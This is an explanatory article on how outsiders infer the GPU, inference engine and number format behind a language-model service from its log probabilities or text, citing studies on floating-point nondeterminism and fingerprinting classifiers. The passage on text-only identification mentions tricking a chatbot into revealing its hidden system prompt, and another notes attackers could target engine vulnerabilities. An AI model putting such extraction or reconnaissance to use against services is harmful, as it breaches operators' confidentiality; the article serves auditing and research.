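# Inferring the hardware and number format behind an AI service: security implications

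## Why answers carry traces of the hardware and number format

Inferring the hardware and number format behind an AI service means working out, from the service's answers, which chip computed them and how many bits the machine used for the model's numbers. Most of these services are large language models that a company runs on its own or rented machines and sells by the request. A customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to each word, but cannot see the machines. The answers still carry traces of the hardware and number format because two computers running the same model on the same input do not produce exactly the same numbers, and the differences depend on the equipment consistently enough for an outsider to use them as evidence.

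### From prompt to token

An AI service uses several layers of hardware and software to answer a prompt. The lowest layer is the accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's A100 or its successor, the H100. The accelerator runs kernels, low-level programs that each perform one step of the computation. The attention kernel handles the step in which the model relates each part of a text to the parts before it, and has competing versions such as FlashAttention and FlashInfer. The inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, is the layer above the kernels. It groups many users' requests into batches, manages memory and spreads large models over several chips. The serving configuration is the combination of accelerator, number format, engine, attention kernel and division of work among chips.

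The engine first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs the whole prompt through the model (engineers call this stage prefill) and keeps the intermediate results in a cache, so that later steps need not repeat the work. After that the model produces its answer one token at a time. Every step is a long series of matrix multiplications, which means sums of products, and it ends in one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The engine turns logits z into probabilities with the formula

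p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

so the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the gap between their logits. Under greedy decoding the engine takes the token with the highest logit. Otherwise it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the next step begins. On paper, greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

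### Number formats

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The value is ±1.m × 2^e, where m stands for the mantissa bits and e for the exponent. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours from 256 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
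| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 32 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 64 |

BF16 is a common choice for serving language models. It keeps the range of FP32 at half the size, but the values it can represent are much farther apart. INT8 and INT4 instead store small whole numbers, plus a scale factor that a group of weights shares.

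Quantization replaces each stored weight with a nearby value from a coarser grid, which produces a slightly different model whatever chip it runs on. Moving the original weights from an A100 to an H100 leaves them unchanged and affects only the order in which the chip adds the products and the points at which it rounds. Quantization usually changes the answers more. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) could tell number formats apart more easily than chips. The next section describes their identification experiments.

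In practice, the effects of hardware and number format mix. Common INT4 systems unpack the weights to FP16 just before multiplying, so a quantized service's answers also reflect how its chip rounds. Changing the chip can also change the format without anyone choosing to. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 on several kinds of hardware and noted that the same FP32 matrix product defaults to BF16 arithmetic on Google's TPU chips, to TF32 (a 19-bit format) on Nvidia GPUs and to true FP32 on an ordinary processor. Even on a single chip, the number format does not fully specify the arithmetic. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), one instruction for multiplying FP8 numbers on an H100 converts them to FP16 first, while another uses FP8 circuits directly.

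### Why the order of a sum matters

With ordinary numbers, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point numbers break this rule, since the machine rounds after each addition. Take BF16 and the sum 256 + 1 + 1. From 256 to 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers lie 2 apart, so 257 does not exist in the format. It falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule sends such a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero, here 256. Adding the other 1 gives 257 again, and 256 again:

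(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The effect is somewhat smaller in practice than in the example, because GPUs usually keep the running total of a matrix multiplication in a wider format and round to BF16 when they store the result. The wider format does not eliminate the effect, however. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed the trace of MᵀM for a 100 × 100 matrix M with every entry equal to 0.01. The trace is a sum of 10,000 equal products, and its exact value is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Just below 1, FP32 numbers lie about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result was one step too low and the H100's was sixteen steps too low. Neither chip was faulty, but the software used a different kernel on each GPU, and the kernels grouped the 10,000 terms differently.

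Kernels differ from chip to chip because they run fastest when fitted to the hardware. A kernel cuts a matrix into tiles and may split one long sum among several cores, and the best way to divide the work depends on how many cores there are and how much memory each has. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, sent identical inputs through Nvidia's standard matrix library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The three chips did not all return the same bits for any of the seven matrix shapes tested. Results from the A100 and the L40S differed on all seven shapes, and those from the A100 and the H100 differed on four. Whenever two chips' results matched, the library had used the same kernel on both. In the other comparisons, 88 to 99% of the output values differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's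 scale.

Chips would still give different results if the order of the tiles were fixed, because part of the difference comes from their circuits. Modern GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers in special units, called tensor cores by Nvidia and matrix cores by AMD. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, explain that these units do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for how computers should round, and that the makers do not document what the units do instead. Earlier tests they cite found 24-bit accumulation on Nvidia's V100, 25-bit on the A100 and 26-bit on the H100.

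*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same product of two four-element FP16 vectors, with a true value of about 0.002, comes out as 0.0020 on an A100 and as 0 on an L40S. This is slightly puzzling, because the paper also finds that the tensor cores of these two GPU generations accumulate in the same way. The difference may therefore come from the kernel that ran rather than from the circuit. An outsider who sees only the result cannot tell which, but this mostly does not matter for identifying a configuration.

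### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Differences in the seventh decimal place would interest nobody if they stayed there. They grow for two reasons: a forward pass contains a great many such sums, each feeding the next, and the values in between keep being rounded to a coarse format. At the end, the engine has to pick one token. Suppose token a leads token b by a gap z(a) − z(b), and a change of configuration shifts the two logits by d(a) and d(b). Token b overtakes when

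d(b) − d(a) > z(a) − z(b).

With a wide gap nothing visible happens. With a narrow one, the answer changes.

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) shows this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, with the question "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" Every run used the same model and greedy decoding, and only the system layers beneath the model changed. The last column is calculated from the probabilities.

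| Engine | Attention kernel | GPU | P(Yes) | P(No) | Logit gap, No minus Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | 0.5 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | −0.25 |

One configuration outputs No, one outputs Yes, and in the middle row the two tokens tie exactly, so the answer depends on how the software breaks ties. The model ran in BF16, where neighbouring values lie 0.125 apart between 16 and 32 and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64. The round gaps between the logits suggest that rounding moved them by a few of these steps, which also explains how such small errors can shift a probability by more than ten percentage points. The table does not isolate the effect of the GPU, because both the GPU and the attention kernel change between the top and middle rows. Only the engine changes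 between the middle and bottom rows.

When rounding differences change an answer, they almost always do so at a near tie between the top two candidate tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Weights published in BF16 convert to FP16 almost without loss, so the switch mainly changes how intermediate values are rounded. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49 and 100% of greedy answers changed. For the small model TinyLlama on 100 school mathematics problems, 59 answers diverged. At the token where they split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the gap was exactly zero in BF16. In the answers that did not diverge, the median gap at the matching point was about 5.9. The error that had built up in the model's layers was much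 the same in both groups, so whether an answer diverged depended on whether it reached a near tie.

Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text and the two answers diverge. In the TinyLlama test, the lengths of the diverging answers differed by 34 tokens on average and by 236 at most. This helps an investigator because a tiny numerical difference becomes visible in the text. However, most tokens carry no information about the hardware, so a good test has to look for prompts that produce near ties between candidate tokens.

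### What changes from run to run and what repeats

A public service may give different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding on the same machine. The source of this variation matters because nobody could read the hardware trace if it were just as unstable.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes the variation between runs to changes in batch size. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts at the end. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how they are rounded. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, which no single customer can see or control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible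 RL Training* (2025), from the team behind the SGLang engine, gives the same account of how batch size alters the splitting of sums. Horace He argues against the popular explanation that the chip's many cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. The kernels in a language model's forward pass almost never depend on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same bits every time.

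He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking it 1,000 times to tell him about Richard Feynman, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. (Such kernels can also serve as a defence, which a later section weighs.)

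That experiment removes the variation between runs on one machine, but it does not make two machines agree. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) incidentally reports an example in which a model of 1.7 billion parameters received identical requests on two GPUs of the same architecture, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with a batch-invariant server. The tokens still differed in about 58% of calls, though accuracy moved by at most one percentage point. Batch effects add noise to the differences between machines, and those differences remain when the noise is removed.

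Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effects of hardware and number format together. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations: two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The most sensitive case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure is equivalent to a little under three problems. The length of its answers varied even more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On the same problems in BF16, the two models that do not write out long reasoning had standard deviations in accuracy below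 2 points.

On MATH500, a larger set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, but more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32. An investigator would therefore find far more differences by comparing tokens than by comparing benchmark scores. In one example of divergence from the paper, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The main results do not isolate the chip's effect, because chip type, chip count and batch size all varied together. In separate comparisons, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. FP32 would remove most of the trace, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so few providers are likely to use it.

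An investigator also has to allow for variation between restarts. Some software times several candidate kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest, which can differ from one start to the next. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), started the same image classifier 33 times on one Nvidia P100 and got four different outputs. Similarly, in Pazienza's AlphaFold runs, recompiling the program changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions on an Nvidia L4 but never on a TPU, whereas moving from one TPU generation to the next changed it in 18%. A deviation can thus repeat for weeks and then change after a restart, even with the same chip and weights.

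### Equivalence classes

Some configurations give bit-identical results, so no test of the outputs can separate them. A set of such configurations is called an equivalence class. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, sorted nine computers into equivalence classes by running small image classifiers on them. Two neighbouring generations of Intel processor fell into one class, and so did two cloud machines of the same generation from Google and Amazon. The 2023 follow-up covered 75 platforms, which produced up to 26 different outputs for the same model and input. Each GPU in the follow-up formed its own class.

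Later work has found GPUs that do share a class. Zhang and colleagues could not tell apart an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation with a similar number of tensor cores. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), which studies a different question, notes in its setup description that variants of the A100 agreed bit for bit, while an RTX A6000 did not match them.

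Class membership also depends on the model. In the 2021 experiment, an AMD processor and three Intel cloud machines gave identical outputs on a small network for reading digits but fell into three separate classes on a deeper one. Möller and colleagues found that an A100 and a virtualised slice of an A100 matched exactly on one image network but not on every network they tried. A test can therefore show only that an output fits, for example, an A100 or anything equivalent to it for that model, and a provider can answer an accusation by naming another member of the class.

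Whether these traces can be detected also depends on how much of the output the investigator sees. According to the 2021 study, small deviations tend to vanish once a classifier shows only its final label, and changed labels were rare in the 2023 study. An image classifier makes one decision per input, but a language model makes one for every token, so its output has more chances to include a near tie that a small deviation could flip.

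Several parties can use these traces. A customer can check whether the service runs on the hardware and in the format it is paying for, and Zhang and colleagues add that the wrong chip may also indicate a different location or security feature than agreed. An auditor who wants to repeat a computation and compare the results needs to know the configuration. The method of Badash and colleagues, for example, reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, but only if the auditor knows which GPU did the original work. A competitor could use the chip and format to estimate what a rival spends on each request. An attacker would be interested in the engine because, as Wimbauer and colleagues point out, researchers have published critical vulnerabilities for both vLLM and SGLang. The provider also has reason to check its own machines, because library defaults can leave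 one running a model in FP16 while another runs it in BF16, which Du and colleagues describe as routine.

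## Identifying the configuration when the service returns probabilities

A service that returns log probabilities is the easiest kind to examine because small numerical differences appear in every answer, not only where two tokens nearly tie. Research on this began with image classifiers. In 2021, Schlögl and colleagues sorted nine computers into equivalence classes by comparing the full list of confidence scores that a classifier gives to its possible labels. They assumed that the investigator has a copy of the model and can choose the inputs. Nearly all the successful results since then depend on this known-model setting.

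In the same experiments, Schlögl and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite, a version of Google's machine-learning software for phones and small devices, which prepares a plan for the computation before carrying it out. They prepared plans on three computers and ran every plan on all three. Each plan produced the same scores wherever it ran, but plans prepared on different computers mostly produced different scores, even when run on the same machine. An investigator would therefore have identified the machine that prepared the plan, which need not be the one that answered the request.

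### Inputs on a decision boundary

Many classifiers return only the winning label, and rounding differences rarely change it. Schlögl and colleagues got around this with boundary inputs, which lie so close to the border between two labels that different machines put them on different sides. To make one, they took an ordinary image x and repeatedly applied the step

x ← x + l · α · δ · sign(∇m(x)).

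The gradient ∇m(x) gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and α sets the basic step size. The factor δ is the gap between the two highest confidence scores, so the steps shrink as the image nears the border. The factor l is +1 or −1 and flips whenever the image crosses the border, so the next step moves it back. In batches of 100 images, the labels differed between machines for 48% of handwritten digits, 12% of clothing pictures and 3% of the small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. An Intel machine labelled one digit a 9 and an AMD machine labelled it a 4, with the top two scores less than a millionth apart on both machines.

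*iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), a follow-up, used the candidate machines in the search itself. A cheap local computer moves the image most of the way to the border. The program then computes the prediction and gradient on every candidate and searches for an image that exactly one processor type labels differently from the rest. With four types of Intel and AMD processor and 400 starting images from each collection, the search succeeded for 70.5% of the clothing pictures and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. One clothing picture was labelled a coat on two old generations of Intel processor and a shirt on everything newer, with confidences of 49.99996% and just over 50%.

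An investigator whose search fails loses only time and can start again from another image. By the paper's figures, about 40 attempts on the clothing pictures, or 85 on CIFAR-10, give a 99% chance of finding an input that singles out even the processor type that is hardest to identify. The larger problem is that the search found no boundary input in reasonable time on ImageNet, a standard collection of much larger photographs. The experiments also did not cover GPUs.

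The intended user was a model's owner who wants to check that a customer runs the model only on licensed machines, an idea related to the hardware locks in a later section. A dishonest customer might send any suspicious-looking image to a licensed machine and everything else to a cheaper one, so the alterations had to be invisible. The alterations met this requirement but were too fine to survive conversion to an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour.

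### Matching returned scores to rented machines

Zhang and colleagues extended this work to GPUs and language models, under the name hardware and software platform inference. Their version of the boundary input compares two machines, H and H′, and searches for the input X that maximises

L(F_H(X), y′) + L(F_H′(X), y).

Here F_H(X) is the model's output on machine H, and y and y′ are the labels that H and H′ give. The loss L grows as an output assigns less probability to the stated label, so maximising the sum pushes each machine's output away from the other's label. The method worked on image classifiers, and the images remained effective after the researchers rounded every pixel to a whole number. It did not work reliably on language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, which the search cannot change by small amounts. The search must also hold the model's intermediate values in GPU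 memory, which rules out large models.

For language models, the investigator reads the returned numbers directly. The investigator lists the candidate configurations and builds a reference system for each one by running the model on a rented machine with known settings. Each reference system receives 256 prompts that ask for 16 random words and supply the first three. Random words work well because many continuations are about equally likely, so the scores of the leading tokens are close together and none is minus infinity. The investigator records the highest scores for each token the model writes (the top 256 in several experiments), then joins four answers into one training example.

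The next step splits every score into its sign, exponent and fraction and treats each part as a whole number, so that a classifier can detect small differences. For example, FP32 stores −0.75 as −1.5 × 2^−1, with a sign bit of 1, an exponent field of 126 and a fraction field of 4,194,304. The next FP32 number further from zero, about −0.75000006, has a fraction field of 4,194,305, so a difference in the eighth decimal place becomes a difference of 1. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that maximizes the gap between groups of examples, then learns which patterns go with which configuration. Finally, the investigator sends the same kind of prompt to the service, and the classifier picks the closest candidate configuration.

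The method learns from examples which bits a chip and its software tend to favour, instead of predicting them. The number format, however, can leave a pattern that is detectable without a classifier. If the engine stores its final logits in BF16 and two logits both lie between 16 and 32, the gap between them, which equals the difference between their log probabilities, must be a multiple of 0.125. In FP16 it would be a multiple of about 0.016, so a gap of 0.047 would rule out BF16. This test fails if the engine computes the last layer in a finer format, and it does not show how the engine stores the weights.

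### Results when the investigator has the model

Zhang and colleagues ran three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in FP16, BF16, an 8-bit format and a 4-bit format. On the same chip, the classifier identified the correct format in 99.5 to 100% of cases. The researchers then mixed hardware and software in four larger tests.

| Candidates | Number | Chance | Accuracy overall | BF16 | FP16 |
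|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000 and L40S, three attention kernels | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% | 100% | 64–74% |
| L40 and A40 under SGLang, two kernels, two parallel layouts | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B on AMD MI300X and Nvidia H100, L40 and A40 | 8 | 12.5% | 97.3% | 100% | 92–97% |
| Amazon Inferentia, AMD MI300X, Nvidia H100 | 6 | 16.7% | 96.4% | 97–100% | 91–99% |

The classifier's 83.9% accuracy, the paper's best-known figure, is an average of 100% on the nine BF16 configurations and about 68% on the nine FP16 ones. An investigator who already knew that the format was FP16 would guess the configuration correctly 11% of the time, so 68% accuracy is still strong evidence, but a single classification is not enough to accuse anyone. The spread from 64 to 74% within FP16 probably means little, because the sampling error with 256 requests per configuration is at least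 three percentage points.

The published accuracies do not show which FP16 configurations the classifier confused. A customer who only wants to know the GPU would be misled if it mistook an A100 for an L40S, but not if it mistook one attention kernel for another on the same A100. In smaller tests on Llama-3.1-8B, all in FP16, the classifier perfectly distinguished an A100 from an A6000 and two attention kernels on one A100, so the difficulty seems to come from having many candidates at once.

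The configuration is probably easier to identify with BF16 than with FP16 because BF16's rounding steps are eight times larger, so intermediate results differ more between machines. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy varied more in BF16 than in FP16, which is consistent with this.

But coarser formats do not always make machines easier to tell apart. In their 2023 study, Schlögl and colleagues converted an image classifier from FP32 to FP16, and the number of equivalence classes among their ordinary processors fell from nine to three. Zhang and colleagues found boundary images that separated an RTX 8000 from an A100 in FP32, BF16, FP16 and two INT8 formats, but none in either of two FP8 formats. Neither card has FP8 circuits, so software emulated the format. Coarse rounding erases most small differences but enlarges the few where the two values fall on either side of a rounding point.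 Perhaps no differences remain in a small image network, while a large language model performs so many more operations that some almost certainly do. This would explain both sets of results, although neither group tested it directly.

The SGLang test is closer to a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues ran the engine with its usual optimisations on cloud machines with four GPUs, and sent requests through the kind of interface customers use. They tested two parallel layouts, one with a complete copy of the model on each GPU and one with two copies that each occupied two GPUs. The FP16 configurations reached about 98% on average, compared with 68% in the 18-way test. The hardware explains little of the improvement, since the L40 and A40 are similar to the L40S and A6000. Production kernels may differ from each other more than the plain ones do, or two kinds of GPU may be easier to tell apart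 than three.

The tests across vendors are harder to interpret. An Amazon chip cannot run Nvidia's software, so every change of chip also changed the kernels and the compiler. With Llama-3.1-70B, the parallel layout changed too: one copy split across two AMD chips, two copies on four H100s, and one copy split across eight L40s or eight A40s. High accuracy in these tests shows that an outsider can recognise each complete setup. Only the L40 and A40 shared both a vendor and a layout, so comparing them gives the best evidence in this group that the GPU itself matters. A customer who wants to know whether a provider has swapped an H100 for an MI300X may not care which part of the setup revealed the swap. But if a provider ran the promised chip with an unusual layout, a classifier that had learned the layout might identify the wrong chip.

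The image results need more caution because Zhang and colleagues report training accuracy, meaning that they scored the classifier on the same examples it had learned from. They argue that an investigator with the model can send the same images to the reference systems and to the service, so the actual task is to recognise familiar outputs. That is reasonable if the service returns identical numbers each time, but training accuracy does not measure how well the classifier would perform if a different batch size or a restart shifted the numbers slightly. The perfect separation of an A100 from two older cards therefore shows that their outputs differ, but it is little evidence of how well the test would work on a live service.

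### Results when the model is unknown

For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, an outsider cannot build a reference system. The best available substitute is to train the classifier on other models and hope that the same traces appear in the closed one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight open language models. They held back one or two, trained the classifier on the rest in four number formats, and tested whether it could identify the format of the held-back models. For this test, the prompts supplied eight of the 16 random words. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

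| Held-back model | FP16 | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | 0% | 86.5% | 4.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 100% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.9% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 9.3% | 60.3% |
| Both of these Qwen models | 85.3% | 27.4% | 45.0% | 79.7% | 59.4% |

The averages overstate how well the method works. Its success rate at recognising BF16 ranged from 0% on one model to 97% on another, and an investigator facing an unknown model could not tell which case applied. Whenever a Qwen model was held back from training, at least one other Qwen model remained in the training set, whereas Phi-3.5-mini had no relative there and scored slightly below chance. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but the classifier may have learned more about the Qwen family than about number formats in general. Longer training also made transfer to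 held-back models worse.

Image classifiers gave better results. The task was to choose among seven formats, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would score 0.144. A classifier trained on the output scores of one network reached average F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.68 on the other networks. It recognised BF16 almost perfectly but usually failed on FP32 and on one of the 8-bit formats. Boundary images transferred much less well, scoring 0.15, 0.21 or 0.35 depending on which of the three networks they were made on. The paper's claim of results up to three times better than guessing in the unknown-model setting comes from these image experiments, while the best ratio for language models is about 2.4.

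All of these transfer tests varied the number format, and none varied the GPU. Zhang and colleagues mention "inferring GPU type from black-box models" in the abstract for their conference paper, but their GPU experiments used models they could run themselves. There is therefore no evidence yet that an outsider can identify the GPU behind a closed model from its probabilities. The provider can run the known-model test on its own service because it has the weights.

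### What has to match

An investigator who has a copy of the model can still fail to tell two configurations apart because they produce the same numbers. Neither of Zhang and colleagues' methods could distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which the previous section placed in one equivalence class. Changing the version of CUDA, Nvidia's basic GPU software, also made no measurable difference to a small image network on an RTX 8000. If that result holds for larger models, the investigator does not need to match the provider's exact CUDA version, but also cannot use the test to find out whether the provider has installed a CUDA update.

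Batch size is a harder problem because it causes unwanted changes in the numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that they had to use the same batch size on the reference system and the target. Some boundary images worked at several batch sizes, but none worked at all of them. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that, on one GPU in BF16, running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most affected logit by 0.28 on average and changed the greedy token on 1% of prompts. A logit change of 0.28 is about two BF16 rounding steps for logits between 16 and 32, which is comparable to the effect of changing the engine in the 1966 World Cup example.

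An investigator using a public service does not control the batch size, so they have to collect reference answers at every likely size or train one classifier on a mixture of sizes. Wimbauer and colleagues, who work from text alone, had some success with a mixture. Sending requests at quiet hours might also help, but the investigator cannot confirm that the batch was small.

A service may also answer successive requests on different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probability of each token fluctuated around its average. They attribute such fluctuations partly to batching and partly to routing between GPUs. Routing complicates classification because each example combines four answers. If two came from an A100 and two from an H100, the example would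 match neither reference system. Classifying each answer separately and then looking at the distribution of results would be safer, but each classification would rest on less data.

A reference system's outputs can vary too, since a restart can change the kernels. In the 2023 study by Schlögl and colleagues, 39 of 99 outputs from GPUs were not repeatable, so one recording from each reference system is not enough. The investigator should restart each system several times and record every variant under the same label. A provider could also make matching harder on purpose, for example by flipping random bits in the scores it returns. A later section covers this defence.

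### Cost and narrower questions

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 60,000 tokens for each configuration. At their price ceiling of 5 cents per 1,000 tokens, each configuration costs at most $3, and 18 cost at most $54. The reference systems will probably cost more, since the investigator has to rent every candidate GPU and get each engine and kernel working on it. The number of combinations grows quickly. Two GPUs, two formats, two kernels and two layouts make 16 configurations, and a method that compares them in pairs needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 classifiers.

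Most investigators do not need to identify the full configuration. A customer who paid for an L40 wants to know whether the service runs on one, whatever kernel it uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore relabeled the answers from their 16 SGLang configurations by GPU, eight as "L40" and eight as "A40". A single classifier then distinguished the two GPUs with 98.5% accuracy. Investigators could do the same for the number format by giving every BF16 configuration the same label.

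Merging reduces the number of classifiers but does not remove the need for varied reference data. The "L40" label worked because its examples covered both formats, both kernels and both layouts that the target might use. If the provider ran an L40 with a kernel missing from the references, the classifier could still output only "L40" or "A40", and the 98.5% would no longer apply. An "A40" result is therefore not proof of an A40 when the service might be using a third GPU. A sensible precaution is to test the classifier on a few configurations absent from its reference data before testing the provider.

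### Which services still return probabilities

All of this requires access to probabilities, which most services do not offer. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Some of these endpoints served open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, for which an investigator can build reference systems. But they returned 5 to 20 values per token, far fewer than the 256 that Zhang and colleagues used in several experiments. With 20 values, the investigator would have to retrain the classifier and would probably need more prompts to reach the same accuracy.

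Fewer of the newer closed models return log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that GPT-5 series models normally return, that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. On Google's forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. An investigator therefore has only the text of those models to work with.

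## Identifying the configuration from text alone

Text carries less information than probabilities, because a rounding difference leaves no trace in it unless a token changes. Wimbauer and colleagues showed in May 2026 that the changed tokens can still be enough to identify the engine, attention kernel and GPU behind a model, a task for which Zhang and colleagues had needed log probabilities. Their investigator sees only what a chatbot's user sees. (Some services hide probabilities but let users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a control that Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used to recover exact logits from text.)

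### What the investigator must have

The method applies to the known-model setting. The investigator needs to know which model the service runs, have a copy of it, and know the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's text). The investigator also needs to collect answers from a reference system for every configuration the service might be using.

The model's name is usually easy to learn because providers of open models advertise it. An investigator who doubts the advertised name can test it with little effort. Bruckner (2026) identified models by asking them, in four languages, for one-word answers such as a random number between 1 and 100.

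A developer who buys access to a bare model knows the system prompt because they write it. A finished chatbot hides the prompt, so the investigator has to trick the model into revealing it, and there are published techniques for this. Wimbauer and colleagues tested three prompts from a public collection, for a writing tutor, a travel guide and a personal trainer, and their accuracy stayed at about 99.7%. The result presumably depends on having an accurate copy of the prompt, because changing a few words alters every later calculation, much as changing the hardware does.

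The standard template for Llama-3.2, one of the models in the study, writes the current date into the system prompt, so the same test can produce different input on different days. Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of problems showed an apparent difference between GPUs that disappeared once they fixed the date. Downloaded copies can also have faults that checking the weights would miss. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* describes a copy of Llama-3.1-8B whose weights matched the original bit for bit but which came with the wrong template. Investigators should therefore compare the exact input tokens before attributing a difference in output to the chip.

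### Finding answers that change

Most questions are useless for this purpose. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in generated text. For small x, the chance that the gap is below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Moving a BF16 model from one GPU to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. Half of all shifts favour the token that is already ahead, so with ρ = 0.1 the chance that a given token changes is roughly

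½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003.

A one-token answer would then differ between two GPUs about 0.3% of the time. For a 200-token answer, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^200, or about 45%. These figures are rough, and the fuller calculation by Cooper and colleagues, which uses the whole range of shifts, typically gave about 1.5 times the measured rate. Because a single token so rarely differs, an investigator needs either long answers or questions for which the model's top tokens are almost equally likely.

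Wimbauer and colleagues used four kinds of prompt that put strain on different stages of the computation:

- Rare tokens act at the input. The model has seldom met them in training, so they produce unusual values in its early layers and probably leave it without a strong preference for what comes next.
- Yes/no questions, like the one about the 1966 World Cup, test the final comparison of logits.
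- Long contexts test prefill and the attention kernel, which has to combine information from thousands of earlier tokens.
- Repetition tests the token-by-token stage. The engine goes back to its cache at every step, and small errors get many chances to change a token.

The investigator then converts each answer to a number, such as 1 or 0 for a yes/no question. The numbers for all the prompts form a list, and the investigator collects these lists from every reference system. They are used to train one classifier to identify the engine, another to identify the attention kernel and a third to identify the GPU. As with the merged GPU labels described earlier, every A100 example helps train the GPU classifier, whichever engine produced it.

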